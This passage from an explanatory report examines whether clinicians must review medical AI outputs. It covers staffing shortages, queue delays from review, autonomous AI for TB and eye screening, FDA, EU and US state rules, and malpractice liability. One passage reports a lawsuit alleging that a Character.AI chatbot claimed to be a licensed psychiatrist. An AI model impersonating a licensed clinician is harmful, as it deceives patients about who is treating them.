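The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the world lacked 14.7 million health workers in 2023 and will lack 11.1 million in 2030. According to WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2024), the 2030 estimate rose from 10.2 million because progress has slowed, and Africa will account for about half the shortage. In September 2026, WHO repeated the estimate and warned that a quarter of doctors are due to retire within a decade (Vojnović, 2026, *Do 2030. godine mogao bi se stvoriti nedostatak od 11,1 milijuna zdravstvenih*). In 2016, WHO had projected a 2030 shortage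 of 18 million. Better data may explain part of the fall since then, according to WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*.

*The global health workforce stock and distribution in 2020 and 2030* projects the shortage with a stock-and-flow model, which starts from the workers each country reports, adds those likely to join and subtracts those likely to leave. Most of the disagreement is over how many workers a country needs. WHO judges need against the median staffing level across countries. In *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, the GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators (2026) set a more ambitious standard. They estimated the lowest staffing level at which countries score at least 80 out of 100 on an index of how well health services reach the people who need them. They put this level at 23.8 doctors and 64.5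 nurses and midwives per 10,000 people. By this standard, the world was short of 34.4 million workers in 2023. The collaborators call their figure aspirational, since a country with few doctors may manage well with more nurses.

By the same standard, high-income countries together lack only 201 doctors. Yet the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* finds a shortage of 2,313 full-time radiologists in the UK alone. That is a shortfall of 32%, which the college expects to reach 40% by 2030. The shortfall is 33% in England and 28% in each of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The college bases its figures on how many consultants the UK would need to meet demand within their contracted hours. Hospitals' own staff currently report only 62% of CT scans in those hours, and overtime and outside companies cover the rest.

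That figure is open to dispute too. The college represents radiologists, and it says itself that doctors order too many scans that don't help patients. If they ordered fewer, the shortfall would be smaller. Comparisons with other countries avoid this problem, but they don't show how many radiologists each country needs. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, France 13.1 and Italy 23.3.

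*Projected health workforce requirements and shortage for addressing the disease burden* uses the diseases people have to estimate how many health workers Africa needs. In 2022 the region had 4.2 million health workers and needed 9.75 million, so it had about 43% of the staff it needed, or between 29% and 61% under other assumptions. It had 369,000 doctors and needed just over a million.

The number of health workers a country needs also differs from the number it can pay to employ. *Global Health Workforce Labor Market Projections for 2030* projected a worldwide shortage of 15 million workers relative to the number of funded jobs. In low-income countries, it projected that both the supply of workers and the number of funded jobs would stay far below need. A clinic there may lack the money to hire a reviewer even when a trained nurse is looking for work.

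| Estimate | Shortage | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, world, 2023 | 14.7 million | Median staffing levels |
| WHO, world, 2030 | 11.1 million | Median staffing levels |
| GBD collaborators, world, 2023 | 34.4 million | Lowest staffing compatible with good coverage |
| Labour market model, world, 2030 | 15 million | Jobs that countries will be able to fund |
| Needs-based model, Africa, 2022 | 5.6 million | Diseases to be treated |
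| Royal College of Radiologists, UK, 2025 | 2,313 radiologists | Demand for scans within contracted hours |

### Why review costs more when staff are busy

When staff are nearly fully occupied, a little extra work makes patients wait much longer. Suppose one reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before review starts is:

λ / (μ(μ − λ))

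The table shows the result for a reviewer who can handle 10 cases an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 47.5% | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Raising a reviewer's load from 8 cases an hour to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. The wait grows this much because cases sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has only three spare minutes an hour to clear the backlog. Halving the flow from 9.5 cases an hour cuts the average wait from almost two hours to about five minutes.

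In the model, cases arrive at random, the reviewer takes them in order, and nobody leaves the queue. Review times vary a lot around the six-minute average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. The waits are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would not usually build up a two-hour wait in one shift. Real departments also let urgent cases jump the queue. For these reasons, the exact minutes matter less than how steeply the wait rises.

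The same arithmetic applies when a doctor has to check an AI's output as part of each case. If the check adds 15 seconds to a six-minute case, the doctor can handle 9.6 cases an hour instead of 10. If 9.5 cases arrive each hour, the average wait rises from just under two hours to about ten hours. If the check adds 30 seconds, the queue keeps growing. A doctor who receives 8 cases an hour could keep up even with the extra 30 seconds, but the average wait would rise from 24 minutes to 42.

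Halving a reviewer's cases rarely halves the work, because the cases an AI can safely handle alone tend to be the easy ones. Suppose 9.5 cases arrive an hour, half taking three minutes on average and half taking nine. If the AI takes the easy half, the average wait falls to about 22 minutes, not the 5 a manager might plan for by assuming the work had halved. That is still a large improvement.

### What patients lose by waiting

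In the UK, 79% of the directors of radiology departments know of patients whose condition worsened because staff shortages caused delays, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. This shows that harm from delay is widespread, but not how many patients it affects. More than a million scans and X-rays in 2024/25 missed the 28-day target for a report. The college also cites research that linked each month's delay in cancer treatment to an increase of about 10% in the risk of death in some settings. The delay may not account for the whole increase, because patients whose treatment starts late may differ in other ways that affect their survival.

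A hospital can compare this harm with the harm from unreviewed errors. Suppose an AI reads scans from 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a dangerous cancer, and misses 5 of the cancers. Of the patients with cancer, 20% die if they are treated promptly, 22% if treatment is delayed by a month, and 50% if the AI misses the cancer and nobody notices until much later. A radiologist who reviews every scan catches 3 of the 5 missed cancers.

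If review delays every result by a month, it prevents about 0.84 deaths among the three patients whose cancers the radiologist catches. But it causes 0.9 deaths among the 45 whose cancers the AI had already found, so patients overall gain nothing. If review takes only a week, the delay causes about 0.2 deaths and review is clearly worthwhile. These figures are invented, and they leave out the false alarms that a radiologist might dismiss. But they show that a hospital can't judge a review policy by its catch rate alone, because a long delay can cause as many deaths as the radiologist prevents.

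The hospital could also avoid most of the harm from delay by sending the flagged patients for further tests at once and having the radiologist review the cleared scans later. But false alarms would then lead to more unnecessary tests.

### Where the alternative is no clinician

Deferral to a clinician is possible only where one is available. In many places that screen for tuberculosis, nobody is trained to read the chest X-rays. Since 2021, WHO has recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret them for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence.

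The software scores each X-ray, and people who score above a chosen threshold have further tests, such as a laboratory test of their sputum. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three independent evaluations of three products. When each product was set to detect 90% of tuberculosis cases, its results overlapped so much with those of human readers that WHO's experts saw little difference. They thought the comparison might understate the software's advantage, because in many clinics the person reading the X-rays has no training in radiology and is less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

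Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis. Software that detects 90% of cases finds 18 of them. With neither software nor a doctor to read the X-rays, the programme finds none. A doctor who reviewed every image might find one of the two cases the software missed. A programme without a doctor doesn't have that option, but it could screen people by asking about symptoms or using a rapid molecular test, both of which WHO also recommends. It should compare the software with those methods as well as with doing nothing.

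If the software correctly clears 70% of healthy people, it will still send 294 of them for further tests, which is little use if the laboratory is already overloaded. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more cases. Scott et al. (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer aided*, point out that the right threshold for screening whole communities, where few people have the disease, remains unclear. The products that WHO evaluated also looked only for tuberculosis. A doctor reading the same X-ray might notice a lung tumour, and patients lose that chance if the software replaces a doctor, but not if there was no doctor to read the X-ray. WHO has since approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

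In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested an AI at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, that had far too few specialists. Three retina specialists there saw patients without appointments. The AI examined eye photographs from 993 people with diabetes who had no known diabetic eye disease. On 54 randomly chosen clinic days, everyone then saw a specialist whatever the AI found. On the other 51 days, patients whom the AI cleared went home, and only those with signs of disease or unusable photographs saw a specialist.

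The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist-hour on days when the AI's decision counted and 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40%. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 such patients an hour on both kinds of day. The entire increase came from the 331 patients whom the AI handled alone, whose places with the specialists went to other patients with diabetes.

Judged against an expert's reading, the AI detected 93.9% of people with disease and correctly cleared 84% of those without it. These rates imply that about 5 of the 331 patients who went home had disease that the AI missed. As a precaution, the clinic told all 331 to come back for an eye examination in three months instead of the usual twelve, which protects only those who are able to return.

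Abramoff and colleagues also report that the specialists' productivity rose 2.65-fold after allowing for the more complex patients they saw. This probably overstates the gain, because they scored complexity only for people in the trial, who were 163 of the 858 patients with diabetes the specialists saw on those days. The trial covered one hospital and one disease, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the software. The trial's main result is still good evidence that an AI working alone can add capacity where patients are already queuing.

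Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI to check its clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The tool, AI Consult, looks for possible mistakes in a clinician's notes during the visit and leaves the decision to the clinician. Penda had earlier tried reminders based on fixed rules, but these couldn't handle the variety of patients its clinicians see. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care (2025)* studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it.

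OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, helped run the study. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites suggests that fewer errors may not mean healthier patients. Still, Penda's approach suits a clinic that has someone to treat patients but no senior doctor to give a second opinion, though it doesn't help a clinic with no clinician.

### Whether poorer patients get a lower standard

Letting AI work alone because clinicians are scarce could mean giving poorer patients care that richer ones would refuse. Poorer patients may also find it harder to complain or sue when that care goes wrong. Comparing AI with no clinician also means treating the shortage as fixed, when it is partly a result of how much governments and donors spend. A health ministry that has software to read X-rays may feel less pressure to train people to read them. The GBD collaborators raise a similar concern about community health workers,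 who can be a sign of investment in primary care but can also be a cheap substitute for more skilled staff.

The main reply is that forbidding the use of AI without clinician review doesn't supply the clinicians to do the reviewing. Training a qualified doctor as a radiologist takes an average of 5.8 years in the UK, and a patient with tuberculosis can't wait that long. Countries can also use AI while they train more staff. Global Issues' *More health workers, stronger systems* (2026) reports that African health ministers, facing a projected shortage of more than six million health professionals by 2035, adopted a ten-year workforce plan in August 2026.

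Another reply is that the standard need not be lower. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the eye-screening system to work without human oversight, so patients in Rangpur got an arrangement also available to American patients. Abramoff and colleagues checked its accuracy on Bangladeshi patients, involved local researchers and got approval from two ethics committees in the country. They say they wanted to avoid "ethics dumping", the practice of moving research to poorer countries to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

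These replies work well for the eye-screening system and less well for a tool that no rich country would allow to work unreviewed. A health ministry using such a tool should be able to show that local patients do better with it than with the care they actually get now, and that those it flags can get treatment. Local trials are the best way to find out. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a randomised trial of this kind. The ministry should also reconsider the arrangement as staffing improves, because a lack of clinicians justifies going without review only while it lasts.

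The objection is strongest where trained clinicians exist but nobody will pay them. Evaluations in those places should also compare the AI with hiring a reviewer, taking the cost into account.

### Reviewers other than doctors

A hospital short of doctors may be able to find other people to review AI outputs. A pharmacist is well suited to review the ibuprofen draft, because pharmacists routinely check for dangerous combinations of medicines. A nurse who knows the patient may notice that the advice doesn't fit her circumstances. The hospital can test pharmacists and nurses with planted errors, as it tests doctors, and the results may differ by type of output.

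Nurses are often scarcer than doctors. In the needs-based model for Africa, the region had 36% of the doctors and 33% of the nurses it needed in 2022. It had 63% of the pharmacists it needed, and the model projects a slight surplus by 2030. But the GBD collaborators, using their own standard, put sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of pharmacists at 549,000 in 2023. A ministry that plans to use pharmacists as reviewers should therefore count the ones it has before relying on either estimate.

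Sharing work among different professions already seems to help in British radiology. In the Royal College of Radiologists' census, 70% of directors whose departments had given more work to other trained staff or added administrative support said productivity had risen, compared with 28% of those whose departments had introduced AI. Both figures are based on directors' impressions rather than measurements, and the 70% figure doesn't separate the effect of using other professions from that of administrative support.

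Hospitals can also share reviewers. In the queue example, cases sent to a single reviewer at a rate of 9.5 an hour wait almost two hours on average. If two such reviewers share one queue, the average wait falls to about 56 minutes. With ten reviewers sharing 95 cases an hour, it falls to about 10 minutes, although each is as busy as before. Waits are shorter because no reviewer sits idle while another has a backlog. This makes remote teams attractive for small hospitals, which in the UK have a 43% shortage of radiologists, compared with 30% in teaching hospitals.

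British hospitals' use of companies that read scans remotely shows the risks of outsourcing. These companies write the reports for about 28% of CT scans, and hospitals spent £241 million on outsourcing in 2025. Yet 86% of directors worry about the quality of the reports, and 90% worry about the extra work they create, such as rechecking them. A remote reader may not know how the local hospital works or be able to speak easily to the doctor who ordered the scan. About three in ten NHS consultant radiologists also do some work for these companies, so part of the extra capacity comes from the same radiologists working longer.

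Remote review is also a problem if the patient leaves before the answer arrives. Abramoff and colleagues cite a completion rate of only 30% for eye care that relies on remote readers, because patients have gone home by the time a reader looks at the photographs. Remote review is safer for a hospital patient who has had an X-ray than for someone who has walked half a day to a clinic and may not come back.

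### Whether the time saved reaches patients

In Rangpur, the time the AI saved went to other patients immediately because they were already waiting. A clinic that works by appointment has to open extra slots first, which may be why US clinicians who saved time with AI scribes saw so few extra patients.

Extra visits don't always lead to more treatment either. The Rangpur clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments a day when the AI's decision counted and 0.70 when it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too short to show whether faster screening saves anyone's sight. Results may be better where the main obstacle is getting patients screened at all. In a randomised trial, an AI working alone increased both screening and follow-up among young people with diabetes (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up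 for diabetic retinopathy in youth*).

So far, AI has saved British radiologists little time. Three quarters of departments use it, most often to help interpret images. In departments that use it this way, 13% of directors say it has reduced the workload, 15% say it has increased it and the rest report no change. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slows stroke reporting because "I have to check the AI and I often conclude that it is incorrect." Some of the tools were new when the college collected the data, so their benefits may not have appeared yet.

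AI can also move the shortage from one group of staff to another. When software makes a scanner faster, the hospital scans more people and the radiologists have more images to read. In the UK, the number of complex scans has already been rising by 5.9% a year, while the number of radiologists has risen by 3.9%. A one-off saving of 4.5% of radiologists' time, as Hovda and colleagues estimated for Norway, would offset a little over two years of that difference in growth.

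Managers may also use the time AI saves to save money. In 2025, 38% of British radiology departments had a freeze on recruitment, twice as many as the year before. If a department with a freeze uses AI to save half a radiologist's time and then leaves half a post empty, its patients wait as long as before.

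## Finding out who must sign and who is liable

A hospital that wants its clinicians to review fewer AI outputs has to find out whether the law allows it. The main general rules on medical AI require developers to build tools that people can check and overrule, but they don't usually require a clinician to check every case. Laws that do reserve a decision for a clinician tend to cover particular decisions, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Even where no law requires a signature, the hospital needs to know who could be liable if an unreviewed output harms a patient.

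### US rules on decision-support software

US law treats most software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It exempts some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that took effect on 29 January, explains the four criteria a tool must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or from sensors such as heart monitors.
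2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion comes closest to a rule about clinician review, but it governs the design of the software. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how a tool works, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. The tool should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. A doctor who ignores this information and accepts every recommendation doesn't break the rule. The criteria are law, but the FDA's advice on how to meet them isn't binding.

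The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. But this urgency test doesn't account for the doctor's workload. A physician with 60 drafts to approve before lunch may have as little time for each one as a colleague in an emergency.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA hasn't defined when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. The revision also removed a discussion of automation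 bias, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. A doctor may therefore get a single answer from a tool that the FDA has never assessed, which leaves more of the checking to the doctor.

The thyroid tool doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses ultrasound images. It is a device even if an endocrinologist reviews every result. But the FDA doesn't require a clinician to review every device's output, and it authorised the eye-screening system in the Bangladesh trial to work without human oversight.

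### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial even after 20 hours of training.

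The article requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally verify each match. It has no such rule for medical AI. But a developer can specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, which could include reviewing every output, so a hospital should read the tool's instructions as well as the Act.

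These duties do not yet apply because an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems that the Act lists as high-risk | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

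Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because device law requires an independent body to assess them, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

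The duties may shrink before they apply. The amending regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, because device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). A hospital buying a tool to use for five years can't yet know exactly which oversight rules will cover it.

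### WHO and the UK

Toro-Tobon and colleagues cite a WHO recommendation that clinicians approve AI outputs before use. The recommendation is advice to governments and health services, and WHO has departed from it where evidence and staff shortages justified doing so, as in its guidance on chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

The UK is still deciding how to change its rules. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, to which the government will respond separately. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under the current rules, software is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The UK regulator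 advises users of such software to consider for themselves what they need to do to use it safely.

In both countries, regulation can therefore give developers a reason to require a clinician's approval. An AI scribe that drafts notes for a doctor to approve may avoid device regulation, while one that acts on its own notes may not. If a scribe avoids regulation, the regulator has not assessed it, so patients depend more on the doctor's review, which may catch few of its errors.

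### Decisions that US states reserve for a clinician

More than a dozen US states have rules on AI in insurers' coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Fewer restrict AI in mental health care. The examples in the table come from Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), the AMA's *State legislative update AI health care* and the National Law Review.

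| State | What the law forbids | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Insurers may not use AI to replace a provider's decision or to deny care on grounds of medical necessity | Enacted September 2024 |
| Arizona | Insurers may not deny a claim or prior authorisation unless a health care provider has independently reviewed it | Passed 2025 |
| Texas | Reviewers for insurers may not use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Passed 2025 |
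| Washington | Nobody but a licensed clinician may deny prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity | In force 11 June 2026 |
| Minnesota, Alabama, Colorado, Georgia | Insurers may not deny care using AI alone, without human review | 25 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 |
| Indiana | Providers may not use AI to submit claims that no person involved in the claim has reviewed | In force 1 July 2026 |
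| Maine, Colorado | Therapists may not let AI conduct therapy, make therapeutic decisions, or write treatment plans they don't review | 29 July and 12 August 2026 |

The insurance laws mostly restrict denials, so an insurer can generally let AI approve treatment without a clinician's review. This is a form of selective deferral in which the proposed decision determines whether a clinician must review the case. It makes sense if the main danger is that patients go without care they need, but it does not protect a patient whose insurer wrongly approves a harmful treatment.

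Small differences in wording matter. If a law forbids an insurer to rely *solely* on AI, the insurer might comply by having a doctor quickly approve a list of denials prepared by the AI. The Texas ban on making a denial even partly by automated means leaves less room for this. Washington requires the human reviewer to evaluate the specific clinical issues. None of these laws sets a minimum share of wrong denials that reviewers must catch, so an insurer could have a licensed doctor review every denial and still not know how many wrong ones get through.

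The laws on therapy in Maine and Colorado require a therapist's review for some uses of AI and prohibit others. A therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan if she reviews it, but she may not let it hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, even if she reads the conversation afterwards.

Laws on AI-generated records range from a duty to tell the patient to a duty to check everything. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. Texas has issued much stricter rules for behaviour analysts, who must personally review all AI-generated treatment materials, verify that they are accurate and document the check in the client's file. That entry is evidence that someone reviewed the material, but it doesn't show how carefully.

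None of the laws in the table covers the reply about ibuprofen. But states also restrict who may practise medicine, and an AI that answers patients on its own could violate those older laws. Pennsylvania has sued the company behind Character.AI on this ground, alleging that one of its chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The courts had not ruled on the argument when Manatt Health described the case. Utah avoided the problem for prescription renewals by giving Doctronic temporary relief from some state rules.

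### Two ways for a doctor to be wrong

In a US malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that a doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. According to Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, the standard is still what a reasonable physician would have done in similar circumstances, whether or not the doctor used AI. A doctor can therefore make the wrong decision without being negligent.

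Suppose the physician approves the draft that tells the woman on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient's lawyer would argue that a reasonable physician checks a patient's medicines before recommending ibuprofen. The physician could hardly defend herself by saying that the AI wrote the advice, because she had the medication list and the authority to discard the draft.

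Liability is harder to assign if few doctors would notice the AI's error. At least 65% of the physicians in the message simulation missed each planted error, so a doctor who missed a similar one could argue that most of her colleagues would have done the same. A court might still decide that the common standard was too low. If it didn't, the patient would have to seek compensation elsewhere, perhaps by arguing that the software was a defective product. The developer could reply that its software produced drafts for a doctor to check. The patient could then recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer, even though the injury was preventable.

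A doctor who rejects a correct output faces a different difficulty, because the AI's warning is on record. Disagreeing with an AI that is more accurate than doctors on average isn't automatically negligent, since the AI may have lacked information about the patient or been unreliable for similar patients. A court should ask whether the doctor had good reasons, but she has to explain them after everyone knows the AI was right.

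### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what the AI had found. The exact figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

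| What the radiologist missed | What the AI did | Jurors who held the radiologist liable |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | Also missed it | 50.0% |
| Brain bleed | Flagged it | 72.9% |
| Brain bleed | Flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its alarms were false | 48.8% |
| Lung cancer | Also missed it | 63.5% |
| Lung cancer | Flagged it | 78.7% |

In the brain-bleed cases described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the radiologist always made the same mistake, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. This difference disappeared when jurors learned how often the AI raised false alarms. When the radiologist had agreed with a wrong AI, telling jurors how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

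Whether the radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

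A hospital might adopt two readings for this reason alone. But the extra reading takes time, and in the heart-sound study, doctors who judged first were no more accurate overall. So two readings may protect the radiologist in court more than they protect the patient.

The jurors in these experiments read a short case and didn't hear from expert witnesses or lawyers. Most real malpractice cases settle out of court, though lawyers deciding whether to settle have to guess what a jury would think. All the cases in the experiments involved missed disease, so the results don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who believed a false alarm and ordered an unnecessary procedure.

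### The endocrinologist's choice

The endocrinologist in the article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues could make a mistake whether or not he orders a biopsy of the lump he thinks is harmless. If he orders it and he is right about the lump, the patient has an unnecessary procedure. If he doesn't and the AI is right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

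The invented figures for the thyroid tool show how the law could push him towards the biopsy. Of 2,000 lumps, the tool would flag 280, including 90 cancers. Suppose the endocrinologist is right about 90% of cancers and 90% of harmless lumps, and his errors are independent of the AI's. He would judge 180 of the flagged lumps harmless, but 9 of those would be cancers.

If he follows his own judgment, 171 patients avoid a biopsy and 9 have a delayed diagnosis. All 9 could show a jury that he had rejected a correct warning. If he orders a biopsy for all 180, no diagnosis is delayed, and the 171 patients who didn't need the procedure are much less likely to sue. Patients differ on whether they would accept 19 unneeded biopsies for each cancer found, but the doctor's legal risk favours the biopsy whatever the patient prefers. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, says that radiologists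 have the same incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to follow-up tests.

The juror experiment suggests that the endocrinologist would benefit from records showing that about two thirds of the tool's alarms are false. A more relevant figure is that 95% of the alarms he rejects are false, but the hospital would know this only if it followed up the patients whose alarms he rejected.

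The thyroid case also shows how review could move responsibility from developers to doctors, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue. The doctor's decision always comes between the AI's error and the harm, since he orders the biopsy after a false alarm and signs the report when a cancer is missed. He was already responsible for his own diagnoses, but the tool adds a duty to detect the mistakes of a system that he didn't design and may be unable to inspect.

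They also point out that regulators assess only some of these tools. Radiology software is usually a regulated device, but hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and general-purpose AI in primary care is often unregulated. The argument is most worrying for the unregulated tools, because the clinician may be the only person checking them. But it is still an argument about incentives and formal responsibility, and there are too few court decisions to tell how much of the cost of liability has shifted from developers to doctors.

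### Whether the law expects too much of reviewers

In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warn that the usual arrangement can reduce a clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving them legally accountable for the decision.

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors describe the burden AI places on doctors as "almost superhuman". Doctors must avoid relying on the AI when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right, often without knowing why it gave its answer. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Myers and his co-authors cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable for bad outcomes involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators.

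Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to provide checklists and simulation training, and to track when following the AI leads to good or bad outcomes. Tracking looks the most useful, because individual doctors may not learn a tool's weaknesses from experience. The physicians who saw whether 60 patients recovered still believed an AI's meaningless labels. A hospital can compare results across thousands of patients and tell its doctors where the tool tends to fail.

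Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, examines how much oversight regulators leave to individual clinicians. The FDA or a national testing laboratory can do some of it centrally, and the hospital that buys a tool can do some. The rest falls to the clinician using the tool, and Price argues that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for it. The FDA's fourth criterion, for example, exempts software partly because a professional *could* review the basis for its advice, without evidence that professionals do so or that they catch errors when they do.

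Price asks how performance standards should allow for differences between reviewers and between the situations they face. One answer would be to test a tool with the clinicians who will use it, working at their normal speed, and to judge it by the errors that remain after their review. A tool that is safe only with an unusually attentive reviewer would then fail.

The *Lancet* essay by Abulibdeh and colleagues puts more of the blame on institutions, arguing that current governance makes individuals responsible while hiding the part played by the organisations that design and deploy AI. A hospital that gives a doctor 20 seconds to review each output has largely decided how carefully she can read it. The essay proposes treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and making institutions liable. Institutional liability would be the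 most direct remedy for rushed review, because the hospital would pay for the consequences of its staffing decisions.

### Why keep a named clinician responsible

A named clinician gives an injured patient someone to ask if a hospital, a software company and the supplier of the underlying model share responsibility for the injury and each refers the patient to the others.

Responsibility also gives a doctor a reason to read carefully. The ibuprofen error is easy to catch for someone who checks the medication list, but a doctor who faced no consequences for missing it might be less likely to check. Malpractice law is also practical, because doctors already carry insurance and courts are used to hearing evidence about what a competent doctor would do. Proving that software was defective may require technical evidence that the patient can't easily get.

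The public seems to want this protection. MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) cites a Health Foundation report which found that people put safety, strong evidence, human oversight and clear safeguards ahead of speed and economic opportunity. According to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said that patients want clear accountability and want AI to support clinicians, not replace them. These preferences are a reason to keep clinicians involved, though people might feel differently about a particular review if they knew how many errors it missed.

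The threat of a lawsuit can improve a doctor's review only for errors she has a fair chance of catching. For other errors, it may encourage unnecessary tests. A fairer arrangement would hold the doctor responsible for checks she can realistically make, and the hospital or developer for the rest. Tests with planted errors could help show which checks are realistic. If competent reviewers with enough time nearly always catch a type of error, it's reasonable to blame one who doesn't look. If most of them miss it, the hospital shouldn't rely on review to catch it.

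A named clinician can also remain responsible for explaining a decision without being financially liable for every mistake in it. A hospital could agree to cover the clinician's liability if she followed its review procedure, then recover some of the cost from the developer.

### Proposals to share liability

The UK's National Commission favours something close to this. It recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state which risks each will control, so that frontline staff don't bear the whole burden after a tool goes into use. A contract can divide costs between a hospital and a company, but it doesn't by itself give an injured patient a claim against either. The Commission therefore also wants health authorities to make sure patients have access to redress.

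Making developers pay for more of the harm would give them a stronger reason to prevent it. Suppose an update costing $1 million would prevent errors that lead to $3 million in compensation. A developer that pays none of the compensation may skip the update unless its customers demand it. One that pays half would spend $1 million to save $1.5 million. Greater liability could also raise prices or keep some useful tools off the market, particularly those from small companies.

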